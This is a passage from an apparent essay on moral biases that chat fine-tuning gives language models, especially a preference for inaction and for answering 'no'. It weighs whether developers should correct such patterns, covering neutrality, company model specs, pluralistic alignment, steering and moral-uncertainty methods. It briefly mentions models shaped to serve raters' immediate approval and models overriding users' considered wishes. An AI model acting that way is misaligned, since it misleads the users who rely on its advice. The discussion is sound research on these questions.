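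In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1, a model Meta released in 2024: the base model, the version Meta fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which researchers fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot version strongly favoured both inaction and the answer "no", while the base model and Centaur favoured neither.

The base model's result would be weak evidence on its own, because a model that can barely follow a question has no stable preference to measure. (The comparison of base and fine-tuned models in the study of the Knobe effect has the same weakness.) Centaur's result is more informative because Centaur had gone through further training and still lacked both patterns. The cause is therefore probably specific to training for chat.

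Cheung and colleagues conclude only that the patterns "likely arise" from this training. Their caution is justified because three versions of one model cannot show which part of the training was responsible, or whether other companies' models acquired the pattern in the same way. Centaur's lack of an omission pattern is also slightly odd, since the people whose choices it was trained on presumably lean towards inaction too, though less than chatbots do.

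Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, calls the result paradoxical, because the training aimed at behaviour that the company and its users considered good. 404 Media quotes the researchers' warning that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI". One possible explanation is that people who rate a chatbot's replies judge each conversation separately. A cautious reply looks responsible whether a family is thinking of arranging surgery or cancelling it. If no rater sees the two replies together, nobody marks the model down for contradicting itself. Maier thinks ratings alone are insufficient and wants developers to test systematically for inconsistent answers with methods from cognitive psychology, which would help if this explanation is right.

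On this evidence, a developer who leaves the pattern alone is often keeping something its own training introduced unintentionally. The same may be true of some partiality patterns, since Yu and colleagues found that later training changed how models represent loyalty.

Developers sometimes deliberately instruct models to favor inaction. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, required a model to "default to inaction" when two of the highest-level rules conflicted. Those rules are mostly prohibitions, so a model that does nothing will usually break neither. The instruction resolves conflicts between OpenAI's own rules and gives a model no reason to advise a family against surgery. But training on many examples of restraint could teach a model a broader habit of inaction than the developer intended.

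Leaving a pattern alone also doesn't keep it in place. In tests by Huang, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off leaned strongly towards the word "no", while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 leaned towards "yes" more than any other model in the group. Pfeffer and colleagues found that two OpenAI models gave very different advice about the same trolley problem. If developers never correct moral patterns, users get whatever leaning the latest round of training produced, and an upgrade can reverse it without anyone deciding to.

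### Whether leaving a pattern imposes less than correcting it

A cautious developer might still argue that retraining the model imposes a moral view on users, while leaving it alone merely allows an existing one to persist. This argument also relies on the doing–allowing distinction, here applied to the developer. Consequentialists reject that distinction, so a consequentialist developer cannot use the argument. Anyone who uses it to defend a model's preference for inaction assumes the distinction that is in dispute.

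The argument is weak even for someone who accepts the distinction. A developer whose own training produced the pattern resembles the person in the earlier example who plants a bomb and then declines to defuse it. The developer also uses the model to answer people every day, so it is giving them advice whichever version it runs.

The distinction is more useful to a hospital that downloads another company's model, since the hospital did not create the pattern. But the hospital still chooses to give patients the model, as an editor chooses to print a column someone else wrote. It would merely allow the pattern's influence if, for example, patients were already consulting the model at home and the hospital said nothing about it.

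A developer can apply the paired-frame test to its own decision. In both versions, the current model has an omission pattern. In the first, an extra round of training would remove it. In the second, a scheduled round will remove it unless someone cancels the round. A developer who does not intervene in either version keeps the pattern in the first and loses it in the second, and so favours opposite outcomes. Because the developer arranged the scheduled training, this is the kind of case in which a deontologist can rarely defend refusing to intervene both times.

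Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a related check in 2006, the reversal test. People who object to changing a quantity in one direction, and would also object to changing it in the other, owe an explanation of why its present value is the best. If a model gives deaths from a vaccine ten times the weight of deaths from the disease, a developer who refuses to lower the weight to five would presumably also refuse to raise it to twenty. The developer then has to explain why ten is right, although the number came out of training without anyone considering it.

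Such explanations sometimes exist. Retraining may disrupt behaviour the developer has not tested, the measurement may be unreliable, or a habit of restraint may protect users as long as the model often misjudges the facts. None of these reasons depends on the doing–allowing distinction, and consequentialists and deontologists can both weigh them. They are also temporary, because better tests or a more accurate model would remove them.

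A deontologist could appeal instead to the difference between intending an effect and merely foreseeing it, which many deontologists think matters morally. A developer who retrains a model so that users will save the most lives intends to change how people act, whereas one who leaves the pattern in place only foresees its influence. But this argument counts only against retraining that is meant to change how users act. A developer could instead retrain a model to stop it giving contradictory advice, and merely foresee that some users will end up closer to one theory.

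### Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi's argument against correction

Dentella and colleagues argue that efforts to remove cognitive biases from language models rest on two doubtful assumptions: that the biases do people no good, and that a model without them would be neutral. Against the second assumption, they describe a self-driving car that is heading for three pedestrians but could turn left and hit only one. A car with a bias towards inaction drives straight on. This is not a neutral choice because, as they point out, no option is neutral when the options exclude each other.

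They are right about this, so it is wrong to advertise a corrected model as having no moral leaning. But this doesn't support leaving the pattern alone, because their own example of a choice that isn't neutral is the car that drives on.

Dentella and colleagues defend biases using a well-known effect of wording. Most people prefer a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent mortality rate, although the risk is the same. They argue that logic is not all that matters when people choose, and that a physician may cite the survival rate to give a patient hope. This is partly right, because a speaker's choice of words often carries information. But suppose the first treatment had an 89 per cent survival rate and the second still had a 10 per cent mortality rate. One more patient in every hundred would die with the first treatment. If a model recommended it because of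 the wording, no theory in this dispute would justify the advice.

For developers, the most important claim is that correcting a bias "presupposes a normative choice". This is true, but a normative choice need not be a contested one. Dentella and colleagues extend their reasoning to the yes–no bias, where it proves very little, because correcting that bias requires only the norm that two wordings of the same question should get the same advice. None of the rival theories disputes that norm. Critics who accuse developers of imposing consequentialism must show more, arguing for each pattern that the norm behind the correction belongs to one theory and not to its rivals.

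Their comparison with social stereotypes shows the same thing. They accept the broad consensus that developers should reduce stereotypes, and they think balanced data can do this. They consider cognitive biases harder because someone must choose how to correct them. But balancing data also requires a choice. If a user asks for a description of a philosopher, someone must decide whether the model should describe a woman half the time or in proportion to women's actual share of philosophers. Stereotypes differ in that people largely agree models shouldn't spread them, but people also agree about some cognitive biases.

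Dentella and colleagues say developers could either try to remove all cognitive biases or keep the ones that work well in practice. They rightly add that deciding what works well requires a view about which outcomes are desirable, and that the answer varies with culture and circumstances. Also, a mental shortcut that suits people, who have limited time and memory, may not suit a model with different limits.

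They go too far in suggesting that both approaches imply a belief in a perfectly objective AI. A developer can correct the advice about surgery because it is arbitrary and still think the corrected model has moral leanings. Their worry about how users will see such a model is better founded, because people tend to trust automated systems too much and may take "debiased" to mean "impartial".

### Neutral reasons and neutral effects

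Political philosophers have studied a similar problem about the state. Charles Larmore argued in *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987) that neutrality is procedural, meaning that it limits the reasons that can justify a political decision. A decision is neutral if its justification does not depend on one conception of the good life being superior to others, even if the decision leaves some ways of life better off than others. When people disagree, Larmore thinks they should argue from beliefs they share.

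Rawls drew a related distinction in *Political Liberalism* (1993) between neutral aims and neutral effects. He thought a just state should not set out to favour any comprehensive doctrine, meaning a religious or philosophical view about how to live one's life as a whole. But he rejected neutral effects as an impracticable goal, because any constitution will influence which doctrines attract followers and last.

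Joseph Raz, a critic of neutrality as an ideal, held in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that being neutral between two sides means helping or hindering them equally. He discusses an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, in which two children ask their father to take sides in a quarrel. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win, and the weaker one may doubt that this is neutral. But a distant country with no ties to either side in a war appears neutral when it stays out, even if it could have helped one side more than the other. A developer resembles the father more than the distant country, because it is already involved with the people its choice affects.

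These philosophers were writing about governments, and mostly about neutrality between conceptions of the good life. A company cannot compel anyone to follow its model's advice, and people who dislike the advice can try another model, though the alternatives may share the pattern. The distinction between reasons and effects still applies to developers. Neutrality of justification means not basing a decision on any contested moral view, and neutrality of effect means not making any such view more or less widely held or acted on.

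| | Correcting the omission pattern | Leaving it in place |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral justification | Two patients with the same illness should not get opposite treatment because one has a booking | Retraining might damage behaviour that nobody has tested |
| A justification that takes sides | Only the number of deaths matters | Killing is worse than letting die |
| Effect on users who follow the advice | More of them choose the outcome that the retrained model favours | More of them keep whatever arrangement already exists |

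Correcting a pattern and leaving it can therefore each satisfy or violate neutrality of justification, and an outsider who sees only the finished model cannot tell which has happened. Even the developer may be unsure, since it is easy to mistake a convenient reason for the real one. It can check by asking what it would do if the training had turned out differently. If it only wanted consistent advice, it should be about as content with a model that consistently opposes diverting the trolley as with one that consistently favours it. If it would retrain the first and release the second, consistency was not its only reason.

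Neutrality of effect is much harder to achieve. Suppose that a proportion *h* of people facing some dilemma would act if they had no advice. They consult a model, which recommends acting with probability *m*. A proportion *f* of them do whatever it recommends, and the rest ignore it. The proportion who act is then

(1 − *f*)*h* + *fm*,

which differs from *h* by *f*(*m* − *h*).

If half of people would act without advice and a fifth follow whatever the model recommends, a model that recommends acting 10 per cent of the time reduces the share who act from 50 to 42 per cent. A retrained model that recommends acting 90 per cent of the time raises the share by the same amount, from 50 to 58 per cent. A model has no effect on the share only if nobody follows its advice or if it recommends acting as often as people would have acted anyway.

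The result also depends on the baseline. Leaving the pattern in place has an effect compared with what users would do without any model, but none compared with what they do now. The second comparison shows no effect only because it treats the developer's earlier training as the natural state of things. Critics of retraining usually rely on this comparison without defending it.

The two models also influence people differently. A model with an omission pattern pushes users towards the surgery if someone has already booked it and away from it if nobody has. Over many dilemmas it may favour neither outcome on balance, but it still encourages people to act as though changing an arrangement needed special justification. A retrained model that always favours the same outcome pushes all its users towards it. A developer that wants to limit its effect on people's moral opinions has to decide which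 influence worries it more.

### How much advice moves people

An early experiment showed that people follow a model's moral advice, so neutrality of effect is not automatic. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl, in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), gave 767 Americans either the lever dilemma or the footbridge dilemma. Participants first read an answer in which ChatGPT argued for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Their judgments moved in the direction of the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most underestimated its influence, and 80 per cent said they would have judged the same way without it.

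The chatbot in that experiment is long obsolete, but the findings concern how people respond to advice, which is likely to change more slowly. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), by the same three researchers, found that people followed advice about as readily without reasons as with them. This was also true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral adviser, so the effect is not specific to machines. The researchers suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma.

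This makes a verdict's leaning more important. People might notice that the case against arranging an operation was thin if they judged advice by its arguments, but if they mainly want someone to settle the question, they accept the model's habitual answer without checking it. They may also trust the source, as Dolan reports Maier's remark that people in another study rated a model's moral advice as slightly more trustworthy and thoughtful than an expert ethicist's.

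*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), the experiment with 124 people described earlier, goes further and found a change in the principles people favoured. A model that consistently applies a theory may therefore make that theory more popular, as well as changing what people do in a particular case. However, the sample was small, and a chatbot with an omission pattern doesn't give users such a clear doctrine to adopt.

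None of this shows how strongly the omission pattern itself affects people. Maier said in July 2025 that this was still an open question, since he and his colleagues had studied only the advice, not people's reactions to it. The effect could be large, because doing nothing is easy advice to follow, or small, because many people who get that advice would have done nothing anyway.

An experimenter could find out by giving people the surgery dilemma and randomly varying whether the operation is already booked. Some participants would get advice from the current model, some from a retrained one, and some none. The difference between the booked and unbooked groups would show how much the existing arrangement matters to people, and comparing that difference across the advice groups would show whether either model makes it matter more. Asking the same people about the doing–allowing distinction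 a week later would show whether the advice affected their beliefs as well as their choices.

Even a small value of *f* can matter when one model advises many people. When a thousand people each consult a different friend, the friends' odd habits partly cancel out, but a single model's habit pushes everyone who consults it the same way.

### What OpenAI has promised

A developer that has publicly committed itself to neutrality also needs to check what it promised. OpenAI's commitments reach further into ethics than most. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) committed the company to avoid "steering users with an agenda" and to have its models answer politically or culturally sensitive questions without promoting one. The Spec it published at the time also covered moral questions. Where people disagree, the model was generally to describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural viewpoints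 without taking a definitive stance, but it was to state plainly that practices such as slavery and genocide are wrong.

OpenAI's wording clearly extends beyond politics and would apply when a user asks whether killing is worse than letting die. But an omission pattern is hardly an agenda, because nobody intended it. The wording fits neutrality of aim or justification much better than neutrality of effect.

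OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) makes objectivity a default that users can override only with an explicit instruction, and commits the company never to compromise objectivity intentionally through the background instructions it gives ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that models often work in situations with no single morally correct answer that everyone can accept. It argues that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to obey or disobey instructions according to its own view of what is good for society.

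This argument is only about why a model should follow a fixed order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users, rather than decide for itself whose instructions to follow. It is not a promise to stay out of moral theory, though it is easy to read as one, and it does not cover what the model should tell a family who asks about surgery. OpenAI also concedes that deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" involves value judgments.

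One of OpenAI's examples illustrates the difference between neutral reasons and neutral effects. A user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply provides the plan, and the rejected one begins by asking the user to justify the business ethically. OpenAI can defend the approved reply by appealing to the user's freedom, without taking a view on tobacco, but the reply still makes it easier to sell cigarettes.

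OpenAI's policy on unintended behaviour bears more directly on the omission pattern. OpenAI acknowledges that training can teach behaviour inconsistent with the Spec, calls this "a serious bug", and says it will fix it by changing either the behaviour or the Spec. Under that policy, a pattern's accidental origin is no reason to keep it, so the company has to decide whether it wants the pattern.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The company reorganised the Spec around five values, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.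 *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a model may take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

The omission pattern appears mostly when someone asks the model for a decision, so the permission to take sides matters here. A family that asks whether to arrange an operation has invited the model to choose. A default against volunteering opinions therefore does little to limit the pattern, and it doesn't prevent developers from correcting it.

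The value of human agency gives OpenAI a better reason to correct the pattern. Newsroom America describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Advice that would have been the opposite if someone had already phoned the hospital does little to help a family do this, and people can see that problem without being consequentialists.

The Spec has moral content of its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, calls the Spec's provisions "deontological principles and rules of action" and contrasts them with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI has not necessarily adopted deontology as a theory, since a consequentialist can also support firm rules for systems that often misjudge the facts. But a company that writes such rules may train a model to reason about users' dilemmas in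 the same way, and would then spread a moral view that it adopted only as an engineering precaution.

Mowshowitz also quotes a passage from the new Spec warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that decides privately what a person "really" wants. Both warnings are relevant to retraining. If raters' approval produced the omission pattern, a model that keeps the pattern may be serving raters' immediate impressions instead of users' considered interests. A model would make the second mistake if it overrode a user's sincere reluctance to kill because it judged that the user would reject that reluctance after more thought.

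### Promises about politics

OpenAI described its separate programme on political bias in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025). It wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and checked the replies for five faults: expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, dismissing the user's viewpoint, inflaming it, and refusing without good reason to discuss the subject. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias.

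Some of these political topics, such as abortion, are also moral topics. But a reply that advises a family against surgery may commit none of the five faults, so a model could do very well on this test and still have a strong omission pattern.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes how Anthropic measures even-handedness. The test used 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking a model to help with opposite sides of the same dispute. Another model then graded whether the two replies were equally thorough and willing. This resembles a paired-frame test, but the model has to help with both sides rather than choose between them.

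*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) used a similar grading method to test 11 models on 14 political and social topics in 16 languages. The grader judged 14.5 per cent of 12,318 pairs uneven. The worst topics were gender, immigration and climate change, on which every model leaned the same way. Across three different graders, the share of even-handed pairs ranged from about 86 to 97 per cent, so a published score depends considerably on which model did the grading.

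They also asked the models to write neutrally about each topic, and measured where the result fell between the same model's arguments for and against. The language of the request explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. Small changes in the request accounted for most of the total variation. Even in politics, where companies have worked hardest on neutrality, a model does not keep to one neutral position across requests.

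A developer could adapt Anthropic's method to moral theory by asking a model to argue for and against the doing–allowing distinction. This would test whether the model explains both sides fairly, but not how it advises users. A model could argue both sides well and still advise every family to leave things as they are.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude is closer to a commitment about moral theory than the company's political test. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to keep calibrated uncertainty across ethical views instead of adopting a fixed framework. A correction that made Claude's advice consistently utilitarian would be hard to reconcile with this, whatever the developer's reasons, and so would an omission pattern strong enough to settle most dilemmas.

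### The federal requirement

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

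The order does not define "ideological", and its examples come from American political disputes, such as those over diversity programmes and critical race theory. A philosophical disagreement about killing and letting die would not normally count as ideological, but it could begin to look that way in a model that advises on assisted dying or abortion, where the same disagreement divides voters. The order also applies only to federal procurement, so it gives a company no duty towards members of the public who use the same model.

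Because of the word "intentionally", the rule is more likely to count against correcting a pattern than leaving it. A company that finds its model's omission pattern and trains it out has made a deliberate change, which a critic could say was made for ideological reasons, while a company that never noticed the pattern has encoded nothing on purpose. Taken alone, this difference gives a cautious vendor some incentive not to look for such patterns.

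The exception for judgments that users can readily discover reduces that incentive. The Office of Management and Budget's December 2025 guidance on the order relies heavily on documentation. Agencies are to ask vendors for material such as acceptable-use policies and model cards (short technical descriptions of a model), and for a way to report outputs that violate the principles. A vendor that corrects a moral pattern for a reason someone might call ideological is therefore much safer if it has written the reason down where users can find it.

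## What to do, and disclose, where the theories disagree

For some patterns, the theories give strong reasons on both sides, so a developer may have no clear reason to write down for its choice. One such pattern is favoring inaction when acting would mean killing one person to save several. The common-ground rule does not require changing this pattern, but the developer still has to release a model that gives some answer in these cases.

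Suppose a fire is spreading through a ship towards a cabin with five people inside. The officer on duty can stop it by flooding a passage with carbon dioxide, but this would kill an engineer sheltering there who would otherwise survive. The officer asks a model whether to flood the passage, and it advises against it. In a second version, an automatic system is about to flood the passage. The officer asks whether to cancel the flooding, and the model advises against that too. The developer has checked that the pattern is real and wants to know what the model should do instead, if anything.

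### Presenting the competing verdicts

The developer could train the model to explain both verdicts and leave the choice to the officer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions the public finds acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers. In the paper, an answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. To find these answers, a developer could survey people, group similar answers and drop those with too little support. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to answer like this.

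The officer would learn from such a model that flooding the passage means one death instead of five, but that many people think it wrong to kill someone who threatens nobody. The officer might also learn that some deontologists would permit the flooding, as they permit diverting a trolley, because the engineer's death is not what stops the fire.

But someone still has to decide how much support makes an answer reasonable. Setting two answers side by side can also make them look equally well supported when they are not. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that 2024 models did this poorly. They also concede that pluralism "may never be completely neutral".

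The more serious problem is that the officer may not have time to choose between the two arguments. If the fire spreads first, the officer will probably do nothing, and the outcome will be much the same as if the model had recommended inaction. The same is true when a model abstains.

Sorensen and colleagues also describe distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as some population does. This suits a model that simulates opinion surveys, but an officer asking about one fire would get an answer drawn at random from that population's views.

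### Letting someone else choose the outlook

A model is steerably pluralistic if it faithfully reflects whatever perspective someone specifies. The shipping company could then choose a Kantian or a utilitarian adviser, so the developer would not have to choose. Researchers usually test this by giving a model a dilemma, a perspective and several responses, and checking whether it picks the response that fits the perspective. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a dataset of 218,000 pairings of a scenario with a perspective.

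The company may not get the outlook it selects. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared asking for an outlook in the prompt with adding a direction to the model's internal numbers, as Shi did. To find the directions, they recorded how those numbers changed when they told the model to use Kantian or utilitarian reasoning instead of just making a decision and giving reasons. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how well it applied each theory.

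Asking for a theory in the prompt raised that theory's score and lowered its rival's, and the two changes differed by three-quarters of a point to a full point. Steering moved both scores the same way, whichever theory the direction came from. In the main experiment, the right direction beat the wrong one by less than a twelfth of a point at every setting. At the strongest setting, between a twentieth and a third of the paired answers were word-for-word identical. Most of each direction represented a general request to apply some ethical theory, so selecting "Kantian" this way would make a company's model apply more ethical theory in general without making it more Kantian.

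The experiment covered only 32 test situations, but the same method did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one. *Where Paths Split* (2026) reports reliable steering between deontology and utilitarianism with a more elaborate technique, which edits a model at the points where its processing of the two theories diverges. A developer using any steering technique should check that selecting one theory makes the model apply the rival theory less.

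Checking verdicts alone is not enough. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models meant to follow an organisation's policy and found that, in one domain, their decisions were similarly accurate but their reasoning differed greatly in how well it matched the policy. On the ship, a model set to "Kantian" might advise against flooding because it respects the engineer's rights or because it still favours inaction. The developer would have to swap the default to find out which reason it was.

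Even a perfectly steerable model leaves a moral problem, because the engineer did not choose the model's moral outlook. Respect for freedom supports letting patients choose the values behind advice about their own treatment, but it is a weaker reason to let a shipping company choose a theory that could lead to an engineer's death. Steering also doesn't determine how to combine several people's choices, and *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) points out that AI agents often represent several parties at once.

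The developer also keeps a good deal of influence. It decides which outlooks to offer and how to define them. A broad label such as "Kantian" hides the disagreement among Kantians about diverting a threat. The developer also sets the default outlook for everyone who never chooses one, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) notes that "the defaults of a model are powerful".

### Weighing theories by credence

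Instead of asking which theory is true, the developer could ask how likely each one is and how much each thinks is at stake. A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that when theories' judgments are comparable, people should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

EC(*A*) = *C*(*T*₁) × *W*₁(*A*) + *C*(*T*₂) × *W*₂(*A*) + …

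Here *C*(*T*₁) is one's credence in the first theory, and *W*₁(*A*) is how choiceworthy option *A* is according to that theory. The argument for the formula is an analogy with uncertainty about facts. A driver who thinks there is probably nobody around a blind corner should still slow down, because hitting someone would be so much worse than arriving late. MacAskill and colleagues see no good reason to treat moral uncertainty differently.

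Suppose the developer has a credence of 0.5 in the view that killing is ten times as bad as letting die, and 0.5 in the view that they are equally bad. On the first view, one killing counts as −10 and five deaths that the officer allows count as −5. There are two natural ways to put the second view on the same scale. Killing and letting die could both count as −10 per death, which is the first view's value for killing, or both as −1, which is its value for letting die.

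| Option | Killing is ten times as bad | Equally bad, high stakes | Equally bad, low stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood the passage (kill one) | −10 | −10 | −1 |
| Leave it (let five die) | −5 | −50 | −5 |

In the high-stakes version, flooding the passage has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (−10) = −10, and leaving it alone has one of 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × (−50) = −27.5, so the officer should flood it. In the low-stakes version, flooding scores −5.5 and leaving it alone scores −5, so the officer should not flood it.

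The two versions rank all options in the same order, so no amount of confidence that killing and letting die are equally bad will settle which version to use. But the choice of version matters a great deal. In the high-stakes version, flooding is the better option if the credence that killing and letting die are equally bad is above 11 per cent, while in the low-stakes version that credence must be above 56 per cent. MacAskill and colleagues give a similar example in which killing is 1,000 times as bad as letting die. With that ratio, the thresholds for the ship would be 20 and 99.6 per cent.

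MacAskill and colleagues reply that the two versions are different theories, and that we should divide our credence between them using the same kinds of argument as elsewhere in ethics. This makes the calculation possible, but small changes in credence can change its result. If the credence in a tenfold difference stays at 50 per cent, moving only 1.5 percentage points of the remaining credence to the high-stakes version is enough to make flooding the favoured option. A developer would struggle to defend a figure that precise, and could easily pick one that gives the answer it wanted.

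They recommend variance voting when there is no fact about how two theories' stakes compare. This method rescales each theory's judgments to have the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean), so that the theories have equal influence before they are weighted by credence. If the developer rescales over the ship's two options alone, the gap between the options is equally large under every theory, and the option with more credence behind it wins. Rescaling over all possible decisions would let a theory count for more on the choices where its stakes are highest, but few developers could do that calculation.

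Absolute prohibitions cause another difficulty. If a theory forbids killing the innocent whatever the consequences, one might represent flooding as infinitely bad, and then even a one-in-a-million credence in that theory would rule out flooding. MacAskill and colleagues answer that infinite stakes cause the same problem under factual uncertainty, so any solution there should carry over to moral uncertainty. They also suggest treating such theories as rankings of the options, with no measure of how much worse one option is than another, and counting the rankings like votes.

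The method gives a steadier answer about partiality because the doubt there is one-sided. MacAskill and colleagues think everyone should have some credence in the view that their family's interests matter more than strangers' interests, and almost none in the opposite view. Even someone fairly confident of impartiality should therefore give their family's interests a little extra weight.

### A parliament of theories

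Bostrom (2009) proposed, as a metaphor, a way to avoid comparing stakes directly. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to one's credence in it, and the parliament decides what to do. Newberry and Ord (2021) specify the procedure in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates bargain as though each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, which gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions.

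Delegates have little to bargain over in a single choice between flooding and not flooding, but a developer sets policy for many decisions at once. Because the question of killing rarely arises, utilitarian delegates might agree that the model should never recommend it, in return for firm advice to vaccinate children and give to effective charities. The resulting model would be reluctant to kill without being reluctant to act, and many people on both sides could accept that.

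Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the parliament can prefer *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*, and that separate votes can produce a series of decisions that is worse than some alternative according to every theory. Settling every decision in one bargain would solve this, but nobody could work out the result. The developer also has to imagine the bargaining and supply the credences, so its views about ethics still affect the outcome.

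### Leaving it to a public procedure

A real assembly would at least bring in other people's views. In a more modest exercise in 2025, OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank four replies to each of several prompts on sensitive subjects. Their preferences agreed about 80 per cent of the time with those of a model applying the company's Model Spec. OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, and its internal reviewers decided which to adopt. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the resulting model as equal to or even better than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. But according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), nobody seems to have meaningfully adopted such methods.

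*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a continuing process for national AI models, with Denmark as the example. Citizens contribute, and a deliberative body marks each provision of the model's constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision has a main wording and one or more minority wordings of equal standing, with a record of who proposed each and why. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves the matter open until someone uses the model. In a simulation, the process stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as 75 per cent of the deliberative body acted in good faith. Because that body makes the final decisions, this condition assumes away much of the danger.

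The ship case may not count as contested. The disagreement is about values and would probably survive informed discussion, as Beltoft and colleagues require. But they also require it to belong to a constituency and to track social position, and Kantians are not a constituency in any ordinary sense. If the provision did qualify, the constitution would still not specify what to tell the officer. Beltoft and colleagues leave that to the people who train and deploy the model, who may present the range of views, follow the main wording or defer to a human.

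A vote would produce an answer, but perhaps not a stable one. Imagine three equal groups ranking three policies for the model.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommend flooding | Give no verdict | Recommend against flooding |
| 2 | Give no verdict | Recommend against flooding | Recommend flooding |
| 3 | Recommend against flooding | Recommend flooding | Give no verdict |

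Two-thirds prefer recommending flooding to giving no verdict, two-thirds prefer no verdict to recommending against flooding, and two-thirds prefer recommending against flooding to recommending it. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the result.

The wording of the question can also affect the vote. People, too, tend to favour inaction, so they may vote against starting the flooding and also against cancelling it. The organisers should ask both questions and show voters any contradiction. Even then, as *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues, a legitimate process can produce a bad norm, and majorities have often endorsed discrimination.

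### Adopting one theory openly

The simplest policy is to train the model to follow utilitarianism, or some form of deontology, and say so publicly. Users could then predict its advice, read the standard objections to the theory, and give the advice less weight if they disagreed with the theory. Testers would also know what to test for.

*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) presents Kyle Bogosian's argument against this policy, which is that when experts disagree so widely, any single theory is unlikely to be right. Picking the most probable theory doesn't help much. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. The theory she finds most probable requires her to kill. She then learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions, and gives each 30 per cent. Both still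 require her to kill, but the theory she finds most probable is now the one that forbids it.

Naming a theory also leaves much of the model's advice unspecified. "Deontology" does not settle whether the officer may flood the passage, and the experiments described earlier trained models on another model's portrayal of each theory. A developer that adopts a theory should publish a set of verdicts along with the theory's name.

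Anthropic aims for Claude to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent" instead of committing it to one theory. Its *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) contrasts training a model to follow clear rules with cultivating good judgment. A model that uses judgment can consider details that a rule would miss, such as whether the engineer might reach an exit in time. But its answers are harder for an outsider to predict, and it still has to give one when the officer insists.

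### When the system has to act

So far the officer has made the final decision. Suppose the shipowner now lets the model operate the gas system's valves. The model can no longer deal with the disagreement by explaining both sides, because the fire keeps spreading while it writes.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) represents such an agent in the standard mathematical way, with a policy, which is a rule that selects one of the available actions in every situation. Here the agent can open the valves or leave them closed. The developer can add a third action, such as calling the officer, but has to specify what happens if nobody answers within two minutes. If the valves stay closed, five people die, just as if the model had decided against flooding. If they open, the engineer dies. Tossing a coin would also answer the moral question, in a way that most utilitarians reject.

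An agent's default therefore amounts to an answer to the moral question, whether or not anyone intended it. Calling the officer still makes sense when there is time, since the officer may have information the system lacks. But the developer has to choose the final default as carefully as it would choose a moral theory, because either choice has the same result for the people on the ship.

### When an imposition is covert

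The critic originally charged that developers impose a theory without saying so. An imposition is covert when the people it affects cannot learn that it rests on a contested moral premise.

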